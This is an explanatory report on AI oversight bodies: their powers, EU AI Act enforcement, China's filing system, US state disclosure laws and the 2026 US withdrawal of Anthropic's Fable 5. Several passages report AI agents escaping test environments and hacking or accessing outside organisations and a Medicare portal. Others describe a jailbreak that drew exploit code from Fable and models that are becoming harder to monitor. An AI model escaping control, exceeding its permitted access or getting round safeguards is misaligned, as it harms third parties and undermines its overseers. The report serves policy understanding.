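# Oversight bodies for AI: powers to audit, enforce and approve, and whether they should differ by sector

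## What does an AI oversight body do?

An AI oversight body is a public authority, or a private body under public supervision, with a legal duty to check AI systems or the organisations that make them. It may be a new agency or an older one whose field now includes AI (such as a medicines regulator, a data protection authority or a vehicle safety office). Much like any product-safety regulator, it gathers evidence about a product, compares the evidence with a rule, and acts if the product falls short. The rule is the difficult part for AI, because most demands that people make of AI systems began as ethical principles, and an official cannot test a system directly against a principle.

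### From a principle to a test

The European Union lists four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which roughly means that people can get an explanation of how the system reached its output. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), a paper on software auditing, lists six narrower properties that other researchers drew from these, including safety, non-discrimination, privacy and accountability. These properties are still too vague to enforce. If a law required only that systems be fair, a company facing a fine could answer that its system had passed a test based on the company's own definition of fairness.

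US vehicle law rules out that answer. It requires every vehicle safety standard to be practicable, to meet a safety need and to be "stated in objective terms", according to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) from the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Suppose a company makes a tool that ranks patients by urgency as they arrive at a hospital emergency department, using their complaint, vital signs and medical history. (The tool is invented, and it returns below.) Safety could become a ceiling on the share of urgent patients whom the tool rates as non-urgent. Privacy could become a ban on showing one patient's record to another, and accountability a log from which an outsider can reconstruct any rating. For fairness, take the tool's false-negative rate in each group of patients *g*:

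$$\text{FNR}_g = \frac{\text{urgent patients in } g \text{ whom the tool rated non-urgent}}{\text{all urgent patients in } g}$$

The requirement might then be that no two groups' rates differ by more than 5 percentage points. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) proposes such a tolerance for predictions of reoffending, using 5 percent as an example. Other tests use a ratio. *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness* (2025) cites the four-fifths rule from US employment law, which requires one group's selection rate to be at least 80 percent of another's.

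An inspector can calculate how often an AI triage tool under-rates urgent patients, but someone has to decide which patients were urgent and which misses count. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% in real-world studies. The rates differ partly because the studies defined under-triage differently. The study with the lowest rate counted only missed urgent cases that could have caused harm, while the one with the highest counted cases the tool rated as less urgent than a nurse did. The review found only four eligible studies, all of simple rule-based tools, and none had compared accuracy between groups of patients.

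A measured gap can also be due to chance. If the tool misses 24 of 400 urgent patients in one group (6%) and 12 of 100 in another (12%), the gap is 6 points, which breaks the rule. But with so few patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the true gap could be zero or twice the measured one. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) reports simulations in which relying on measured gaps alone produced both false alarms and missed problems. A usable requirement therefore has to set a sample size. It also has to settle which side loses when the evidence is unclear, by requiring either the maker to show that the gap is small or the authority to show that it is large.

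A harder problem is that "fair" can reasonably be defined in several ways, and these conflict. Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) compare two of them in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*. Equal error rates mean that the tool misses the same share of seriously ill patients in every group, while calibration means that a given risk score carries the same real risk in every group. An imperfect model cannot achieve both when the groups' underlying rates differ, as they did in the larger of the team's two Boston datasets, where about 39% of white patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 14% of Black patients' visits.

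*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the conflict between equal false-negative rates and calibration with two groups, in which 50% and 30% of people are true cases. A single cut-off score misses 28.2% of true cases in the first group and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's cut-off reduces its misses to 26.6%, but on the same figures, about 54 of every 100 people flagged in that group are then true cases, compared with 73 in the first. The paper suggests that equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that triggers a second look, and calibration for a score that a physician reads against one threshold.

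Even after that choice, a maker could close the gap by making the tool worse for the patients it serves best. Lett and colleagues avoided this by lowering the false-negative rate for the worst-served group instead. A lawmaker could get a similar effect by setting a maximum rate for every group as well as a maximum gap. Human triage is not a simple standard to compare against either. In a US registry of children's emergency visits for mental and behavioural health, *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* found under-triage in about 1 in 12 visits, and more often for Black and Hispanic children than for white children.

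All of these tests require the AI to have a specific use. For example, a general-purpose language model has no false-negative rate for urgent patients until somebody uses it for triage. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (2026) therefore argues that auditors should concentrate on the finished application, where risks become measurable.

### The powers, in order of force

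Once a requirement exists, an oversight body can have powers ranging from a right to ask questions to a veto over the whole business. The powers below are ranked by how much they restrict the firm. The ranking is rough, since a huge fine can hurt a firm more than an order to rewrite a manual. A body may also have a strong power but lack a weaker one.

| Power | Access the body needs | Staff it needs | Legal authority it needs |
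|---|---|---|---|
| Collect information and incident reports | Documents, test results, logs | Analysts who can read them | A duty on firms to answer and report |
| Inspect | Premises, records, software | Inspectors and engineers | A right of entry, or a court order |
| Audit, or order an audit | A working system and suitable test data | Auditors independent of the maker | A right to test, or to make the firm hire a tester |
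| Set standards | Evidence about what is technically possible | Subject experts and drafters | Delegated power to write binding rules |
| Fine | Proof of a breach | Investigators and lawyers | A penalty set in statute, with appeal |
| Order changes | The cause of the fault | Engineers who can check the repair | Power to require corrective action |
| Suspend or recall | A way to reach every copy in use | People able to assess risk fast | Power to stop sale or use |
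| Approve before deployment | The full test evidence for each product | Reviewers for every application | A ban on deploying without approval |
| License the firm | Management, finances, safety procedures | Supervisors in continuing contact | A ban on the activity without a licence |

Even the mildest power, asking for information, can face legal obstacles. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a US agency needs clearance from the Office of Management and Budget to ask ten or more parties the same questions, and the process includes two notice stages of 60 days each.

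Inspection goes further because officials choose what to examine. Under the EU's general law on checking products, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), national authorities must be able to arrive unannounced, enter business premises, and demand access to embedded software when they need it to judge compliance. They must also be able to buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them.

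An audit is a structured check of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone who did not build it. The term covers checks of different scope. *Examining the Black Box* (2020), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and DataKind UK, uses "algorithm audit" for both a bias audit, which is a narrow check for bias, and a regulatory inspection, which covers compliance more broadly. For social media platforms, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2021) listed six audit methods, from reading the code to running fake user accounts and recording what the system shows them. Each method needs some access, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes the trade-offs between that access and trade secrecy, privacy and cost. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that opaque systems, patchy documentation and a lack of standard tools make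 auditing difficult even where access exists.

The two main kinds of standard are performance standards, which set a result and leave the method to the firm, and specification standards, which prescribe the method (Ogus 2001, *Regulatory Institutions and Structures*). The maximum error gap is a performance standard. A rule that the maker must train on records from at least ten hospitals would be a specification standard. Officials can check a specification standard more easily, but it goes out of date sooner and may not produce the intended result.

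Regulators seldom start with their strongest sanction. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's 1992 "enforcement pyramid", they begin with persuasion and use coercion last. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* calls this arguably the most influential recent model of enforcement. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises that the law must allow graduated responses, from a simple warning to prosecution.

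Withdrawal stops a product that is still in the supply chain from reaching customers, while recall gets back products they already have. Software can't be physically returned, so the definitions in the original EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, count disabling the system as a recall.

Prior approval means that nobody may deploy a system until an oversight body has examined test evidence and approved it. Licensing gives a firm or person permission to carry on an activity. Ogus treats the two together, but approval concerns whether a product is good enough, while licensing concerns whether a firm is fit to be in the business. GW Regulatory Studies, a centre at George Washington University, separates them and also describes pre-market notice, a weaker requirement under which a firm must tell the regulator before selling a product but need not wait for approval. A regulator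 might require a licensed firm to get approval for each product, or let it release whatever it likes within the rules.

### Before deployment, after it, and by agreement

Under self-certification, the maker can deploy a product without government approval by declaring that it meets the rules. The regulator checks afterwards. The United States regulates cars this way. NHTSA does not approve vehicles in advance, and a compliance testing programme has run since 1968. The European Union instead uses type approval for cars, in which an authority approves a design. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), the maker then issues a certificate with each vehicle stating that it matches the approved type.

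For many other products, and for the high-risk uses of AI that the AI Act lists, Europe relies on conformity assessment, the procedure for showing before sale that a product meets the legal requirements. Sometimes the maker may do the assessment alone. Otherwise the maker must use a notified body, a private or public organisation that a member state has designated for this work. Once products are on sale, market surveillance authorities check them and can demand changes, withdrawal or recall.

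Nearly everything described so far assumes a body that can compel developers to cooperate. An advisory body can publish test methods, but it can test a system only if the developer agrees, and the developer decides how much access to give and for how long. This arrangement can produce good technical work, and a developer may well show more to a tester who cannot punish it, but the testing stops if the developer refuses. In evidence to the UK Parliament on the regulation of online platforms, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that Ofcom, the communications regulator, needed clear power to inspect any platform within its remit whenever it chose. The DRCF, a forum of British digital regulators, reports that many regulators can already audit algorithms during an investigation.

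An authority that uses compulsory powers also has duties. Under the EU product rules, it must state the exact grounds for an order and first give the firm at least ten working days to be heard, unless the danger is too urgent to wait.

### One triage tool, from design to update

In the emergency department example, licensing and standard-setting can both affect the company while it is still designing its tool. If the country licenses makers of medical AI, the company needs a licence before it starts, and may have to show that it employs a qualified safety officer and keeps proper records. Standards affect the design itself. Because the engineers know that regulators will compare false-negative rates between groups, they have a reason to collect enough records from small groups to measure those rates.

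The next stage is testing. An advisory body could offer to test the tool on its own patient records, but the company could decline. Under self-certification, the company would run the tests, sign a declaration and start selling. Where the law requires a notified body, an outside assessor would review the evidence before the tool went on sale. Under prior approval, hospitals could not use the tool until the authority approved it, and the authority might respond to a 6-point gap measured on 100 patients by asking the company for more data.

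Suppose the tool passes and forty hospitals buy it. A market surveillance authority can then obtain a copy and test it, or order an audit at a hospital whose patients differ from those in the company's trial. In the eighth month, the tool rates a man with an atypical heart attack as non-urgent, and he dies in the waiting room. If the tool's error contributed to his death, the event is a serious incident under the AI Act. The incident must then be reported to the authority, which asks for the logs, sends inspectors, and finds that the tool has been missing older patients at three hospitals. The authority can order the company to correct the fault and, in the meantime, suspend the tool's use at those hospitals or everywhere. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the authority also has an express duty to respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk system, and that recall is one of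 the available measures. If the company had known about the misses and kept quiet, it would probably be fined, and under a licensing regime it could also lose the right to make such tools.

The company repairs the fault by replacing the underlying model. The hospitals see the same screen and product name, but the tested error rates are those of the old model. The AI Act requires a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the tool's intended purpose. The maker can release an update without a fresh assessment if it described the update in advance and tested it within limits the assessor accepted. Much therefore depends on how broad the company's plan may be, since a system that changes every month could otherwise spend most of its time either under review or running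 in a version that no outsider has examined.

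## Which bodies can already compel AI developers, and to do what?

At the end of 2026, the European Union and China have the strongest statutory powers over AI developers. The European Commission can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, fine the makers and have a model taken off the market. China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot from the public until it passes a security assessment. California and New York mostly require disclosure, and Britain's AI Security Institute can't compel anyone. (The US federal government also vets some new models, but under no AI statute of its own.)

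### Who supervises what in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task, while a system is a finished product, such as an emergency department's triage tool. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the rules on models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises those that EU institutions use, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

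The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and gave the AI Office more AI systems to supervise. The Office alone now supervises systems whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, except for some that stay with national authorities, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

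Suppose OpenAI sold a tool for ranking job applicants, built on its own model. The AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while national authorities would supervise the employers who used the tool. If a Danish start-up built the same tool on OpenAI's model, the Danish authorities would supervise the start-up, and the AI Office would supervise only the model. A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

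### Which systems need an outside assessor

Most makers of high-risk systems may do the conformity assessment themselves. Annex III of the Act lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and border control. Of these, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can require assessment by a notified body. Their makers can avoid this by fully applying harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance.

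For AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the law for that product. The Act treats this AI as high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment, but some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it applies harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council confirmed that adding high-risk AI does not remove that option. To use it, the manufacturer must also apply standards, or equivalent EU specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Those standards are late, so the option is of little use yet.

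The triage tool could fall into both groups, because Annex III lists emergency triage and the tool may also be a medical device. If it does, the procedure in the product law applies.

Under the Act's high-risk rules, makers therefore largely certify their own systems. The nearest thing to central approval is a new task for the AI Office. When a high-risk system under its supervision needs an outside assessment, the Office must have it tested before release. It must delegate the work to notified bodies, and the maker pays. Since the Office supervises little of the AI in regulated products, this task will probably cover few systems other than biometric ones.

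### Access, inspections and fines

The AI Office has most of the powers in the ranking when it deals with models. It can obtain documents and information under Article 91, evaluate a model and gain access to it under Article 92, require corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Access can include the source code. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules on how a developer must provide access, how the Commission selects independent experts and how a company can respond to preliminary findings. These rules have been in force since 10 August 2026.

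The Office can't require developers to get approval before they release a model, and the Act's articles on models give it no right to enter a developer's offices.

The Office does have a right of entry when it investigates the systems it supervises. Its officials may enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a court's permission, the Office must apply for it. The right applies only within the EU, which limits its value against developers whose main laboratories are in the United States.

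The Office can seek information about a system through a simple request or a formal decision. A company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but the Office can fine it for a misleading answer. If the Office issues a formal decision, the company must answer or face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The Office can also make a company's own promises legally binding and close the case, then reopen it if the company breaks them.

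Under the EU AI Act, a model developer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The same maximum applies to most breaches by makers of AI systems. The maximum is €35 million or 7% for practices that the Act bans outright, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading an authority.

Small companies face the lower of the two figures instead of the higher. The Omnibus extended this treatment, except for banned practices, to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. For most breaches, the maximum fine for a mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million fell from €15 million to €3 million.

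### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before that deadline, and took effect three days later. It delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The maker of the triage tool would not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk duties, although medical-device law could already apply.

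The European Parliament and Council explained in the preamble that the technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for outside assessment were late, which made compliance more expensive than lawmakers had expected. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would act as their single point of contact, although the deadline had been August 2025. Companies can hardly be blamed for missing standards that nobody has written. But the authorities' lateness is an odd reason to release companies from their duties, and lawmakers could have kept the duties and told authorities to be lenient with fines at first.

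To ease the shortage of assessors, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already check regulated products also check the AI in them, provided that earlier checks covered certain requirements of the AI Act. These bodies have 18 months, until January 2028, to apply for designation under the Act itself. The duties for AI in products begin about six months later, so the concession mainly helps makers who want an early assessment. Whether there will be enough assessors in August 2028 depends on how many bodies apply and how fast governments process the applications.

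The delay also exempts more systems from the rules. If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them. The exemption ends when the maker significantly changes the design, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. So a company that finishes a hiring tool in autumn 2027 has good reason to release it before December. How long the exemption lasts will depend on which software updates count as significant.

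The Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. It also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It did not delay the AI Office's powers over models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted while the amendments were still under negotiation.

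### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, described the requests. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of the model, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine.

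Two incidents from the summer soon became the main test. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that takes actions itself to carry out tasks) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

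The Commission's public statements have been more forceful than its formal steps. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November it was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December it was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

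It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this puts testing outside the AI Office's powers. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test. If the lawyers are right, the Office cannot act at the stage when an agent is most likely to behave unexpectedly. The Commission could answer that a model attacking another company's computers is no longer merely being tested, or that developers of the most powerful models must secure them at all times. Both arguments seem plausible, but the exemption is broadly worded, and the Commission would have to defend its reading in court.

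Staffing also constrains the AI Office. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), close to the 40 people reported to be working on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising models by 2030 (Lawfare). The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the normal budget process.

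According to Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups have also told EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. An information request doesn't allow this, since the company still writes the answer. The power to test a model directly would allow it, if the Office has enough engineers to use that power.

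### China's filing system

China comes closest to requiring state approval before release. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. For a public chatbot, the company normally submits its documents and test results to the CAC's provincial office, which reviews them and passes them to the national office. In practice, the company has to wait for the regulator to accept the filing before release.

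A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee set numerical thresholds for the assessment. It told companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from political content to discrimination, privacy and trade secrets. At least 90% of the answers in a sample had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

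The CAC counted 302 filed generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year. A state can evidently run a prior-approval system at this scale without stopping the release of chatbots. The count is much weaker evidence that prior approval makes AI safer. The tests mostly cover what a model says, especially about politics, and an agent that could break into another company's network might pass them easily. The CAC publishes the services that pass but not those it refuses, so outsiders can't calculate its refusal rate.

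The CAC's powers continue after release. Officials can inspect a service, and the company must then explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. Under the Measures and related laws, authorities can order corrections, suspend a service or impose penalties, and they can have foreign services blocked.

### Britain and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has no statutory power to demand access to a model, so developers give it access by agreement. In 2024 it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. It can report a dangerous result to the developer and to ministers, but can't delay the release or fine anyone. Other British regulators can compel companies within their own fields, such as data protection or online safety, but none has a general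 power over frontier models.

Australia's government announced plans for an AI regulator on 10 November 2026, after an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The regulator can't compel a developer to do anything until legislation gives it powers. Even after passing its AI Act, the EU took two years to make its first formal request to a model developer.

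### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks. The strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. The state doesn't judge whether the framework is good enough, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

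Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An AI agent's hack of another company might not qualify if nobody was hurt, even though similar incidents led the EU to question OpenAI and Anthropic.

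New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties on large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, and creates an office for the work within the state's financial regulator. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, compared with 3% in the EU. Bad publicity and lawsuits may worry such a company more than the fine does. Neither law requires the state's approval before release. (Illinois has gone further on audits, with a law requiring outside ones from 2028.)

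| Body | What it can compel | Approval before release? | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, for models | Information, access for testing, corrective measures, withdrawal or recall, fines | No | Information requests since 24 August; formal investigations under consideration |
| EU AI Office, for systems it supervises | The same, plus entry to premises in the EU and daily penalties | Only for high-risk systems that need an outside assessor | High-risk duties not yet in force |
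| EU national authorities, for other systems | Information, inspection, corrective measures, withdrawal or recall, fines | No | High-risk duties not yet in force |
| EU notified bodies | Evidence from makers who need a certificate | Yes, for some biometric systems and regulated products | High-risk duties not yet in force |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Security assessment, filing, inspection, corrections, suspension | Yes, in practice, for most public chatbots | Routine; 302 services filed by the end of 2024 |
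| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | No | Tests models by agreement |
| Australia's planned regulator | Nothing yet | Not yet settled in law | Announced on 10 November |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | Published frameworks, incident reports, penalties through the courts | No | Duties in force since January |
| New York's new office and attorney general | Published frameworks, incident reports, penalties | No | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |

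## What happened when the United States began vetting models before release?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two new models, and OpenAI limited the first release of another after White House officials asked it to. No statute gives a federal agency the power to approve AI models. These actions were the closest the country had come to prior approval of AI, but there were no published tests or clear way to appeal.

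### Testing by agreement, and the order of 2 June

The government already had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. On 5 May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. NIST, its parent agency, reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. Like Britain's AI Security Institute, CAISI works by agreement and can't delay a release.

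In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an alarming ability to find and exploit flaws in software. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. It also gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

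Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, although press reports described them as a review before public release. It adds that the order sets no date by which the public must get the model. A company and the government could in theory keep it among partners indefinitely. The order also doesn't specify what should happen if officials find something alarming near the end of the 30 days.

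Under section 3(c), nothing in these provisions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* presents this clause as a rejection of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. It also argues that the order creates a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, which a mandatory system would need. The order does call for a benchmark for hacking, but not for biological weapons or loss of control.

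### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

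On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer. It later explained that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

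The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was, as Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could repeat the test. The government published no comparable evidence.

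Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays another reason, which an unnamed official gave Axios: the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own defences. Anthropic could fix a bypass with a better filter, but it could only wait for the government to secure federal computer systems.

Anthropic eventually built the filter, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own technical staff thought well of safeguards that the Commerce Department had found inadequate. The department let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June,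 and Fable returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", CyberScoop reported, although the government had disclaimed preclearance four weeks earlier.

More testing before release might not have prevented any of this. Anthropic had spent weeks, and thousands of hours in total, testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But everyone expected narrower jailbreaks to turn up, and nobody had agreed in advance how bad one would have to be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find.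 On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on added ability. A regulator might reasonably weigh these criteria differently, but it would at least have to state the weights it used.

### What export-control law allows

US export law covers intangible technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a controlled item abroad. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The department usually makes such rules in public, but it can send one company a confidential "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips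 and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The Anthropic letter, however, applied to every foreign national in the world.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the letter's wording poorly matches the law it cited. One cited rule concerns military-intelligence users from listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter also covered Canadians and Danes and didn't identify any military-intelligence use. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

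A more basic doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer, and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay on the company's servers. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and the department said in 2016 that potential access alone isn't a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

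The government's best reply is probably that enough of a model's answers could amount to a copy of it, because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

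Rozenshtein still considers the department's authority plausible. Some of a model's answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to develop hacking tools already on the control list. The difficulty, according to Harvard Law Review, is that the letter restricted the models and didn't mention particular answers.

Even if the letter was lawful, export control would make a poor permit system, because it can keep a model from foreigners but can't stop Americans from misusing it. Americans lost access to Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so a developer that verified citizenship could have kept serving them. A general permit system would need a basis in statute, and Just Security expects the courts to quickly strike down a system without one. Under the "major questions" doctrine, the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation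 from Congress before an agency claims power over something so economically important. If courts treat models or their answers as protected speech, a permit system would also need clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to a judge.

Current law limits judicial review of the department's decisions. The Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion Legaltech, a company, sued on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the question undecided.

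### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's turn came two weeks after Anthropic's. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to limit the launch of its new GPT-5.6 models, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release.

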